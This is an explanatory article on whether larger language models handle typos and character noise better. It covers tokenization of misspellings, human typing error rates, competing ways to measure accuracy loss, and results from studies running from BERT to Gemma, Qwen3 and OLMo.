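# Do Larger Language Models Tolerate Typos and Character Noise Better?

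## What is spelling noise, and how is a model's tolerance of it measured?

Spelling noise is any unintended change to the characters of a text, such as a wrong letter, a missing letter, or two swapped letters. People often introduce it when they type to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model tolerates spelling noise if it answers noisy text about as well as clean text. Whether larger models tolerate it better depends on how noisy the text is and, to a surprising degree, on how one measures the drop in quality.

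### Models, parameters and tokens

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts little by little until the model's predictions fit the training text. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) compares nine models that range from about 0.2 billion to 13 billion parameters.

Comparing a small model with a large one, however, often means comparing two amounts of training data as well. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) train models of several sizes on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be optimal. Their larger models therefore learn from more text, which usually contains more typos.

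Studies often test two model designs, encoders and text-generating models. An encoder takes in a whole text at once and converts it into numbers, from which a small added component can pick a label. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers hid words in ordinary text and trained the model to fill them in. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A text-generating model, also called a decoder-only model, is trained to predict the next token from left to right, so it can answer a question by writing. After this training alone, it is called a base model. If developers train it further to follow requests, it becomes an instruction-tuned model, as chatbots are. Some models, including Google's mT5 family, combine an encoder with a text-generating part.

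Most models of either design work on tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model uses each token's number to look up a set of learned values. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) train fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, whose vocabularies range from 259 entries, for one that works on single bytes, to more than 256,000. Most tokenizers assign a common word to a single token and split a rare one into several. Misspelled words are usually rare, so they tend to be split.

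In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how models put words together from their parts, "development" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits the misspelling "develoment" into three: "de", "vel" and "oment". The model then has to recover the meaning of "development" from these pieces instead of from the one token it has learned to connect with that meaning.

Some typos do less harm. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that BERT's tokenizer splits "robustnesss" into the usual pieces of "robustness", "robust" and "ness", plus an extra "s". Tokenizers can also split the same typo differently. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "doctro", for "doctor", into "doct" and "ro", while that of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Some very common typos may not be split at all. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to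 have "teh" in its vocabulary than one built from carefully edited text. Typos can also cause errors without splitting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, both words were single tokens, yet six of the fourteen models that had answered the original question correctly failed.

Misspellings add to a problem that every model already faces in clean text, where it must connect different tokens with one word. Rabe and colleagues list the ways GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" with and without a leading space, a capital letter or a punctuation mark, and count 22 distinct tokens.

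### The four basic typos

Researchers commonly sort typing errors into four types. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues, who built a generator of human-like typos called MulTypo, explain how each type arises at the keyboard. In the table below, the misspellings of "development" come from *From Tokens to Words*, and the misspelling of "nature" comes from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), an early study of BERT.

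| Typo | Usual cause | Example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The finger hits a neighbouring key | nature → natuee | nat, ue, e |
| Insertion | The finger catches a second key | development → develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |
| Deletion | A keypress fails | development → develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Transposition | Two hands get out of step | development → develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |

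The misspelling "natuee" also contains "nat", a word unrelated to nature. The extra "f" in "develfopment" is a random typo, an edit that ignores keyboards and typing habits. A person would be unlikely to type it there, because "f" is far from both "l" and "o" on an English keyboard. Human-like typos either come from real people's mistakes or follow the layout of the keyboard. Scrambling, which puts the letters inside a word in random order, changes a word much more than a slip of the finger does.

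Collections of real mistakes have gaps too. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues gathered theirs from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and kept only pairs of words that differ by one character edit. They measured edits by Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as two edits, so their collection leaves out ordinary transpositions such as "teh".

### How often people mistype

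*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence on physical keyboards. On a typing-test website, 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. On average, 1.17% of the characters in the finished sentences were wrong. People corrected many more mistakes as they typed, and 6.3% of all keypresses were Backspace or Delete. In a sample of 783 typists, counting both corrected and uncorrected errors, the rates were 1.65% for wrong letters, 0.80% for missing letters and 0.67% for extra letters. Swapped letters were not counted separately.

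Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, repeated the exercise with 37,370 volunteers, who used their own phones with whatever autocorrection these had. The volunteers left 2.34% of characters wrong in the finished text, twice the figure for keyboards. Of these errors, 56% were wrong letters, 33% missing letters and 11% extra letters. The participants in both studies were mostly young and interested in typing, and they were copying text that stayed in front of them. Someone composing a hurried question to a chatbot may leave more errors.

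Typing studies measure errors per character, whereas tests of language models usually measure them per word, and the two rates are easy to confuse. If every character independently has the same chance *c* of being wrong, a word of *n* letters contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. For five-letter words, the 1.17% of characters that people leave wrong on keyboards corresponds to errors in about 6% of words, and the 2.34% on phones to about 11%. Both estimates are rough and probably a little high, because errors tend to cluster in the same word. By the same formula, a noise rate of 10% per character damages about 41% of five-letter words.

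Zhao and colleagues damage 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in a question. The 10% rate is close to what people leave uncorrected on a phone, and the other two are stress tests. The actual rate of damage can also differ from the rate a researcher sets. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues allowed noise in up to 20% of a sentence and in no more than four words, which damaged 8% to 15% of tokens, depending on the language and the dataset.

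The same noise rate can damage more words per example in one task than in another. Their English test of logical inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, has about 27 tokens per example, and their English set of spoken commands has about 9. Both have noise in 14% of tokens, or nearly four damaged words per inference example and little more than one per command. They give this as the reason all their models lost more on inference. A difference between two tasks may therefore come from the length of the questions rather than from what the tasks demand.

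### Four ways to count the loss

Let *C* be a model's accuracy on clean text, *N* its accuracy on the same questions with noise added, and *G* the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on a test with four choices. On a hypothetical four-choice test, noise lowers a small model's score from 50% to 45% and a large model's from 90% to 84%.

| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model | Question it settles |
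|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | *C* − *N* | 5 points | 6 points | How many more answers per hundred go wrong? |
| Relative loss | (*C* − *N*) / *C* | 10% | 6.7% | What share of the correct answers disappears? |
| Chance-corrected loss | (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *G*) | 20% | 9% | What share of the score above guessing disappears? |
| Error ratio | (1 − *N*) / (1 − *C*) | 1.1 | 1.6 | By what factor do wrong answers multiply? |

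Noise hurts the large model more when measured by absolute loss or error ratio, but less when measured by relative loss, with or without the correction for chance. All eight numbers are correct, so which of the two models tolerates noise better depends on the measure.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues measure absolute loss, which suits someone who runs a service and wants to know how many extra failures typos will cause. But a model with low accuracy can't lose much. A model that scores 30% on a four-choice test can drop only five points before it is guessing, so a small loss is not evidence that it tolerates typos well.

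Relative loss puts models with different clean scores on a common scale, which is why Altıntaş and colleagues chose it. Zhao and colleagues also use it, but with the sign reversed, so a drop is negative. On a multiple-choice test, however, part of every score comes from lucky guesses, which typos cannot remove.

The correction for chance assumes that a model can solve a share *S* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then *C* = *S* + (1 − *S*)*G*, so *S* = (*C* − *G*) / (1 − *G*). For the small model, *S* falls from 33% to 27%, a loss of one fifth, and for the large one it falls from 87% to 79%, a loss of about one eleventh. Dividing the fall in *S* by the clean value of *S* gives the formula in the table, because 1 − *G* cancels. The assumption is crude, since a model that cannot solve a question seldom picks evenly among the options. It may rule out two of them or lean towards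 the first. The measure also becomes erratic when the clean score is close to the guessing rate, because the divisor is then nearly zero.

The error ratio has the opposite problem when accuracy is high. A model that drops from 99% to 98% accuracy has doubled its errors, although a user would hardly notice. The doubling matters most to someone who must find and fix every mistake.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the measures are calculated. If two models lose the same number of points, the one with the higher clean score always has the smaller relative loss and the larger error ratio. Larger models usually have higher clean scores, so relative loss tends to favour them and the error ratio tends to favour smaller models.

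In the invented example, the large model would have to score 89% under noise to match the small model's error ratio, 85% to match its absolute loss, 81% to match its relative loss, and 77% to match its relative loss after correction for chance. Between 77% and 89%, which model counts as more tolerant depends on the measure. The large model is the better choice whichever measure is used, because it answers 84 of every 100 noisy questions correctly and the small one answers 45.

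Zhao and colleagues compute relative loss on scores averaged over several tasks, which makes it harder still to interpret. Guessing scores about 33% on one of these tasks, a three-way inference test, and almost nothing on another, a set of mathematical word problems. The same relative loss in the average can therefore reflect quite different losses of ability. The average also includes a translation score, and one minus that score is not a share of wrong answers, so the error ratio would have no clear meaning there.

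Detecting small differences also requires large tests. The general part of the benchmark by Altıntaş and colleagues has 40 basic questions in each language, so a single changed answer moves the score for that language by 2.5 points. They resample their results 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and some of their relative losses are slightly below zero, meaning the model scored higher on the altered text. They also picked questions that more than 70% of their models answered correctly in clean form. This leaves room for scores to fall, but it may exaggerate the losses a little, because a question that a model only just gets right is more likely to be included than one it only just gets wrong, and almost any change to the wording can make the model get such a question wrong.

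## Did larger models tolerate typos better in the BERT era?

After BERT's release, researchers found that an encoder could lose much of its accuracy from a single typo, but they seldom asked whether a larger encoder would lose less. None of the four main studies published between 2019 and 2022 compared two sizes of the same model. The best evidence on size came in January 2025, when Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested two encoders alongside seven larger models with up to 13 billion parameters. On two of their three tasks, larger models tended to lose less, although the published averages partly hide this.

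### Worst-case typos, 2019 and 2020

The earliest tests used the most harmful typos that could be found rather than typical ones. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their program then swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a letter inside one of the longer words, trying different edits until one changed BERT's answer. If no single edit worked, it kept the one that lowered BERT's confidence most and searched for a second. People could still read the results. In a check of 50 reviews that BERT now got wrong, 48 had kept their sentiment.

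*Adv-BERT* (2020) calculated which word most influenced BERT's error and tried keyboard typos in that word rather than in every word. For comparison, it also put typos in random words and in the least influential word.

| Study | Task | Typos per text | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues, 2019 | Sentiment of film reviews | One, found by search | 90.3% | 45.8% |
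| | | Two, found by search | 90.3% | 24.6% |
| | Recognising paraphrases | One, found by search | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| | | Two, found by search | 89.0% | 31.0% |
| *Adv-BERT*, 2020 | Sentiment of film reviews | One, in the most influential word | 92.9% | 69.0% |
| | | One, in a random word | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| | | One, in the least influential word | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| | Questions about a passage | One, in the question's most influential word | 88.2 | 45.9 |
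| | | One, in a random word of the question | 88.2 | 60.5 |

The scores for questions about a passage are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

Both searches exaggerate the harm that ordinary typing does. Guessing would label about half the reviews correctly, so a score of 24.6% can only come from a search that continues until BERT fails. The random-word results are biased in the same way, but less, because the program picked the word at random and then tried several typos in it. With ten typos in random words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 39.3%, again below guessing. An ordinary typo would probably lower BERT's accuracy on reviews by less than the 6.8 points in the random-word row. Accuracy fell much more on questions, perhaps because a short question has few other words to make up for a damaged one.

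BERT's size does not explain these failures. Pruthi and colleagues ran the same search against much smaller networks trained on the same reviews. One looked up whole words in a list and treated every unknown word as the same blank. Its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one typo, which left it almost 13 points ahead of BERT. A typo could at most blank out one of its words, whereas each new misspelling gives BERT a different set of tokens, and the search can try them all. But small size alone did not protect a network. One that read single letters, and so also received a new input for every misspelling, fell from 70.3% to 32.6%.

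BERT could often have worked out the intended word from the rest of the sentence. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) hid a word in each of 2.55 million English sentences and asked BERT to choose between real words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". BERT chose correctly in 96.6% of cases. This task is easier than reading a typo because the other words were clean and there were few candidates, but the result suggests that the misleading tokens that typos produce hurt BERT more than a lack of context did.

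The most effective fix in 2019 was a small model placed in front of BERT. Pruthi and colleagues used a word recogniser with a single layer of 50 units, which raised accuracy after one worst-case typo from 45.8% to 75.0%. Fine-tuning BERT on misspelled reviews instead raised accuracy to at most 47.0%.

### Random typos, 2021 and 2022

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) made at most one random edit in each text instead of searching for edits. They tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large, which have about 340 million parameters each, and ELMo, an older design with 93.6 million. Their seven kinds of character noise included common misspellings from a Wikipedia list and, less relevant here, changes in capitalization.

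Averaged over these seven kinds of noise, ELMo, the smallest model, lost the fewest points on all five tasks. In classifying questions by the type of answer they called for, ELMo fell 8.8 points from 84.8, while RoBERTa-large fell 17.1 points from 93.1. ELMo's relative loss was also smaller, at 10% against 18%, so its lower starting point does not account for the difference. Yet both models ended at 76.0 on that task, and in choosing the sentence that answers a question, RoBERTa-large stayed ahead under noise, at 81.5 against 77.7.

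ELMo builds its representation of each word from letters, and Moradi and Samwald thought this was why it coped well. Two comparisons between models of equal or nearly equal size support this explanation. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that reads letters instead of word pieces. On a medical inference test, it beat ordinary BERT by less than one F1 point on clean text and by about five points when 40% of the test words had typos. *ByT5* (2021) compares two models with 1.23 billion parameters, one that reads bytes and an mT5 model that reads tokens. The mT5 model's performance fell more under every kind of noise. Reading letters therefore seems to help against random typos, although Pruthi's small letter-reading network was still vulnerable to typos found by search.

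In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues collected human mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history. Language experts judged the noise realistic up to a level that ranged from 5% of words in Hindi to 20% in German, and the researchers used 5% for logical inference. Some of these errors were real words in the wrong place. In the Spanish list, for example, the most common "error" for "de" was "del".

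Cooper Stickland and colleagues compared mBERT, a multilingual BERT with 179 million parameters, and the base version of XLM-R, which has 279 million. Both models were trained on each task in English and tested in several languages. Noise lowered XLM-R's accuracy on inference from 76.69% to 74.38% and mBERT's from 70.82% to 68.44%. Both lost far more when they had to label every word of a flight request, for example as a city or a departure time. There XLM-R's F1 score fell from 71.45 to 62.30 and mBERT's from 64.95 to 55.17. The researchers suggest that a model can ignore one damaged word when it labels a whole sentence but not when it must label that word.

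XLM-R lost an average of 1.9 points on the three sentence-level scores, and mBERT lost 2.2. On the three word-level scores, XLM-R lost an average of 6.7 points and mBERT 6.6. The extra 100 million parameters made no consistent difference. The two models were also trained on different text, so even a clear win for one would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

More training on noisy text, by contrast, had a large effect. After extra training on sentences from before and after Wikipedia edits, and fine-tuning on requests with artificial noise added, the same XLM-R scored 84.07 on clean flight requests and 80.68 on noisy ones. The drop caused by noise shrank from 9.2 points to 3.4 with no added parameters.

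### Comparisons within one model family

Direct comparisons between sizes of one encoder are rare, and those that exist came later. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (2024) tests models that list a patient's likely diseases, including on text with typos. At the usual confidence threshold, typos lowered the score for having the true disease on the list from 99.94 to 98.08 for BERT-base, and from 99.83 to 97.83 for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. These losses are almost the same, at 1.9 and 2.0 points. Errors rose 32-fold for BERT and 13-fold for DistilBERT, but BERT's ratio is higher only because it made almost no errors on clean text. The two models did differ at a stricter threshold, which removes any disease the model rates below 95%, and DistilBERT lost much more there than at the usual threshold.

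The results for worst-case changes are mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports how often deliberate attacks succeeded against several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early text-generating family from OpenAI. Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often against the larger BERT and RoBERTa models but more often against the larger GPT-2 models. Size made little difference, since all the success rates were between 42% and 47%. Fine-tuning made every family easier to attack, but success rates rose less for the larger models in each family.

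### Nine models from 0.2 to 13 billion parameters

The study by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues covers a much wider range of sizes, including mBERT, XLM-R, five sizes of mT5, and two decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each, Falcon and BLOOM. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish examples, leaving out any language the model didn't cover, and then compared its scores on clean and noisy test sets.

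The three tasks were logical inference, with 5,010 test questions per language; sorting spoken commands by purpose, with 1,400; and finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, with 10,000 and no Hindi. For the first two they used their list of Wikipedia typos, which also includes grammatical errors such as the French "je veut" for "je veux". For the third they used a program that imitates keyboard slips, because Wikipedia's editors seldom need to correct misspelled names.

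The table gives each model's average absolute loss over all tasks and languages, followed by its results on inference. The last two columns show relative and chance-corrected loss, calculated from the inference scores with 33.3% as the score for guessing.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average loss, all tasks (points) | Inference, clean | Inference, noisy | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss | Chance-corrected loss |
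|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.18 | 3.58 | 77.07% | 70.60% | 6.47 | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| XLM-R | 0.28 | 3.29 | 79.85% | 73.73% | 6.12 | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| mT5-300M | 0.3 | 2.47 | 69.08% | 64.60% | 4.48 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| mT5-580M | 0.58 | 2.95 | 79.49% | 73.61% | 5.87 | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| mT5-1B | 1.2 | 2.76 | 83.80% | 78.32% | 5.48 | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| mT5-3B | 3.7 | 2.64 | 86.04% | 80.90% | 5.14 | 6.0% | 9.8% |
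| BLOOM-7B | 7 | 4.27 | 85.05% | 79.67% | 5.38 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 3.67 | 86.97% | 81.27% | 5.70 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| mT5-13B | 13 | 2.27 | 87.25% | 82.88% | 4.37 | 5.0% | 8.1% |

The largest mT5 has the smallest average loss. The smallest, mT5-300M, has the second-smallest loss of all nine models, although Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues write that it is the most vulnerable of the family. In their own figures, mT5-580M has the largest loss of the five mT5 models. Without mT5-300M, loss falls as model size increases, from 2.95 points at 580 million parameters to 2.27 at 13 billion.

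Much of mT5-300M's good showing comes from its low clean score. On inference it loses 4.48 points and mT5-13B loses 4.37, a difference of about six questions in each language. But mT5-300M starts from 69.08% and mT5-13B from 87.25%, so the small model loses 12.5% of its score above guessing and the large one 8.1%. Measured this way, mT5-300M drops from second place to sixth on inference, and the nine models rank almost exactly by size. The exceptions are mT5-3B, which does slightly better than the two 7-billion-parameter models, and mT5-300M, which is level with a model nearly twice its size.

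The result is different when measured by error ratio. Noise multiplied the number of wrong answers by 1.14 for mT5-300M and by 1.29 to 1.37 for the four larger mT5 models (580 million parameters and up), with no steady trend among those four. Scores on noisy text matter more than the error ratio for choosing a model, and on those mT5-13B leads mT5-300M by 18 points.

Most of the improvement with size on inference is in English. Between mT5-580M and mT5-13B, the accuracy lost to typos in English fell from 10.20 points (84.45% to 74.25%) to 5.25 (91.28% to 86.03%). In Hindi, both models lost 5.11 points. English was also the most heavily damaged, with typos in 4,475 verbs, compared with 2,240 in Spanish and 2,227 in French, where typos fell more often on small words such as articles. Larger models may gain most where the damaged words carry much of the meaning, though English also dominates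 most models' training text.

Losses on spoken commands also shrink with size, from 0.94 points for mT5-300M to 0.34 for mT5-13B. However, every model scored above 97% on the clean commands, and the losses amount to about 13 extra mistakes in 1,400 commands for mT5-300M and 5 for mT5-13B.

Name-finding shows no such trend. The five mT5 models lost between 1.94 and 2.57 points, and the losses did not follow model size. But none of these models had learned the task well. Their clean F1 scores, which here combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are right, ranged from 38 to 53. mBERT fell from 90.17 to 86.29, and XLM-R from 88.23 to 84.80. These two encoders lost 4.3% and 3.9% of their clean scores, and the mT5 models lost between 3.9% and 5.3%. Part of the mT5 family's lead in the overall average therefore comes from its low clean scores on this task, which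 left fewer points to lose.

The mT5 models also differed in more than size. For the inference task, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained the three smaller models for six passes through the data, and the two larger ones for two passes at a tenth of the learning rate. They also reported only the run with the highest clean score out of two or three, so we can't tell how much differences of a few tenths of a point would change in another run.

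### Were decoder-only models more fragile?

Falcon and BLOOM have the largest average losses of the nine models despite their 7 billion parameters. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues offer two reasons. Both models were trained on less text than mT5, and both learned to predict the next token, which may prepare a model less well for finding names than learning to fill in hidden words does. A decoder-only model reads from left to right, so it may have to label a name before it has seen the words that follow.

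Falcon's and BLOOM's results fit a weakness in name-finding better than a general one. On that task, Falcon's F1 score fell from 50.67 to 45.98 and BLOOM's from 58.11 to 49.79, the two largest losses. On inference, both did about as well as expected for their size. The published averages cover different languages for different models, because Falcon has no results for Hindi or Turkish and BLOOM has none for German or Turkish. Across English, Spanish and French, which all nine models cover, mT5-13B lost 4.44 points, Falcon 5.56, BLOOM 5.67, mT5-3B 5.68 and mBERT 8.46.

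An earlier comparison also provides evidence against a general weakness in decoder-only models. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) tests BERT, GPT-2 and T5, the English predecessor of mT5, under eight kinds of change to the text. GPT-2 is the only decoder-only model of the three, and its internal representations changed least under several of them. Character changes were among the most damaging overall.

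Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also tried to repair BLOOM's name-finding by fine-tuning it on noisy text. In English, the drop in score caused by noise shrank from 6.12 points to 3.36, but about four fifths of that change came from a lower score on clean text, which fell from 45.68 to 43.45. The noisy score rose only from 39.56 to 40.09. The improvement was more convincing in Spanish, where the noisy score rose from 56.75 to 59.49 and the clean score fell from 66.39 to 64.41.

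## Within one family of open models, do the larger ones lose less?

The mT5 results suggested that larger models lose a smaller share of their correct answers to typos, but they came from one family of an older design. Zhao and colleagues tested three families of the type now used in chatbots: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. All three are open models, meaning their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their scores, while Qwen showed no steady trend. The number of points lost did not fall steadily with size in any of the three families.

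### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo adds typos to a text one at a time.

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen noise rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos. At 10%, a text of 50 words gets five typos and a text of four words gets none.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more mistakes in long words. A 12-letter word has twice the chance of a three-letter one.
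3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the letters in between spaced evenly. In a five-letter word, the last letter has a one-in-three chance and the second letter one in six.
4. It picks an edit. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and replacement, deletion and transposition have 28.25% each.
5. It checks that the edit is valid and has really changed the word, and tries another kind of edit if not. It then halves the word's weight and goes back for the next typo.

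A word can receive a second typo because the weight only halves, so at high noise rates the share of damaged words is somewhat lower than the rate suggests.

The edits follow each language's keyboard layout. A wrong or extra letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the intended one. Two letters swap places only if different hands would normally type them, and the last letter of a word can swap with the space after it, which turns the German "der Teile" into "de rTeile".

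MulTypo does not add typos to numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a wrong number would change the correct answer. It skips any word that contains a number word. Taken literally, this rule also protects "money" (which contains "one") and "often" (which contains "ten").

To check that the typos look human, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences with errors. Half had typos from MulTypo, and half had the same kinds of edits made without regard to keyboard layout. English readers found an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the 15 others. MulTypo did better in every language tested except Arabic. Readers found sentences less natural as the noise rate rose.

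### Eighteen models and five tasks

Each family contributed a small, a medium and a large model, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested a base and an instruction-tuned version of each, 18 models in all, but they give numerical results on size only for the nine instruction-tuned models.

The tests covered 12 languages, though only two of the five tasks existed in all of them.

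| Task | What the model does | Languages | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | 7 | Up to 1,000 per language |
| Belebele | Answers a four-choice question about a passage | 12 | About 900 per language |
| MMMLU | Answers four-choice exam questions | 6 | Up to 1,000 per language |
| MGSM | Solves school-level maths word problems | 7 | 250 per language |
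| Flores200 | Translates into and out of English | 12 | 500 per direction |

The researchers put typos into passages, questions and answer options but kept the instructions clean. Each prompt included three solved examples, with typos in the questions but not in the answers. The gap between clean and noisy scores barely changed when they used zero, one or five examples instead.

### Losses at 10% noise

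Zhao and colleagues published each model's average noisy score and its relative loss. Dividing the noisy score by one minus the relative loss gives the clean score. For the largest Gemma, 59.11 / 0.963 is 61.4, so typos lowered its score by 2.3 points. The other clean scores and absolute losses in the table come from the same calculation.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss | Chance-corrected loss |
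|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% | 33% |
| | 4 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% | 8% |
| | 12 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% | – |
| | 7 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% | 17% |
| | 13 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% | 13% |
| | 4 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% | 12% |
| | 8 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% | 9% |

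The medium model loses the most points in every family. The small model has few correct answers to lose, while the medium one has many more and may get some of them right by such a small margin that a typo makes them wrong. The largest model loses fewer points even though it gets more answers right.

From the smallest to the largest Gemma, the clean score rises by almost 38 points, but the absolute loss barely changes. The relative loss falls from 9.9% to 3.7% almost entirely because the clean score is higher. This is still a real improvement for users, since the larger Gemma starts with more than twice as many correct answers that typos could turn wrong and loses about the same number.

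The last column corrects for guessing. If the five tasks count equally, blind guessing would score about 16.7: 33.3 on XNLI, 25 on each of the two four-choice tasks, and close to zero on maths and translation. OLMo's smallest model scores only 18.0 on clean text and falls below the guessing level under noise, so its relative loss of 9.5% is almost meaningless. For Qwen, the relative loss showed no improvement from the smallest model to the largest, but the corrected loss is about the same for the two smaller models and lower for the largest. The correction is only approximate, because a model that gives no readable answer scores zero rather than the guessing rate. But it suggests that the smallest Qwen looked robust partly because lucky guesses made up more than half of its clean score.

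Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Each model answered 1,750 maths questions and between 6,000 and 10,800 questions in each of the three tasks with fixed answers. A rough calculation that treats the questions as independent gives a margin of error of nearly one point on each absolute loss. The three Gemma losses are therefore too close to tell apart, and so are the three OLMo losses. The 2.3-point gap between the two smaller Qwen models is probably real.

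Qwen also covers the narrowest range of sizes. Its largest model has less than five times as many parameters as its smallest, compared with 12 times for Gemma and 13 times for OLMo. On clean text, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen scores only 1.6 points more than the 4-billion one, so comparing these two models is not a strong test of the effect of size.

### Why size can help and still guarantee nothing

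Zhao and colleagues describe these results in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in their introduction that "model size does not guarantee robustness", but conclude in their section on size that larger models "present improved robustness under typos".

Relative loss fell with size in two of the three families, and the noisy score rose with size in all three. But every model, including the largest, lost some of its score at 10% noise, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost a larger share than one with 1.7 billion.

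The averages also cover tasks that typos affect very differently. At 10% noise, the Qwen models' average hardly changed on XNLI but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on Belebele. On maths problems, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at 70% noise. Users can expect a smaller loss when a model sorts messages than when it solves problems.

### Harder maths problems

School-level problems such as those in MGSM have been public for years, and some may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a problem can answer it even from a damaged version. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, which could make them look more tolerant of typos than they are.

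Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They gave the problems to the three Qwen3 sizes in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali, at noise rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. Accuracy fell for nearly every model and language as the noise increased. The largest Qwen lost less accuracy than the two smaller ones, but its losses were still noticeable at the higher rates.

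The AIME results are better evidence for an effect of size than Qwen's relative losses on the five-task average, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999 and guesses are almost never right. But there are only 60 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Zhao and colleagues also published the accuracies only as a graph, without a loss for each size. The AIME results therefore support the trend but don't show how large it is.

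### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

The trend is clearer across a wider range of sizes. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems in English. In one experiment, they kept every letter the same but bypassed the usual tokenizer and gave the model each character as a separate token, so "the" became "t", "h" and "e".

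This isolates part of the harm a typo does. It breaks every word into pieces, far more than a few typos would, but leaves every letter correct.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Normal tokens | One token per character | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 | 59.3% | 1.8 |
| | 1.7 | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 | 31.3% | 2.8 |
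| | 4 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| | 8 | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| | 14 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 | 3.3% | 1.6 |
| | 32 | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| | 70 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | 5.7% | 1.8 |

Absolute and relative loss both fall sharply with size. Absolute loss falls from 34.9 points for the smallest Qwen to 2.6 for the largest. Unlike in the MulTypo results, the smallest models started with many correct answers and lost many of them. Most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Above that, the loss shrinks slowly and unevenly.

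The 8-billion-parameter model loses more than the 4-billion one, but it lost less with MulTypo's typos. The order of neighbouring sizes in one family can easily change from one test to the next, so comparing only two or three sizes may show no trend or a reversed one.

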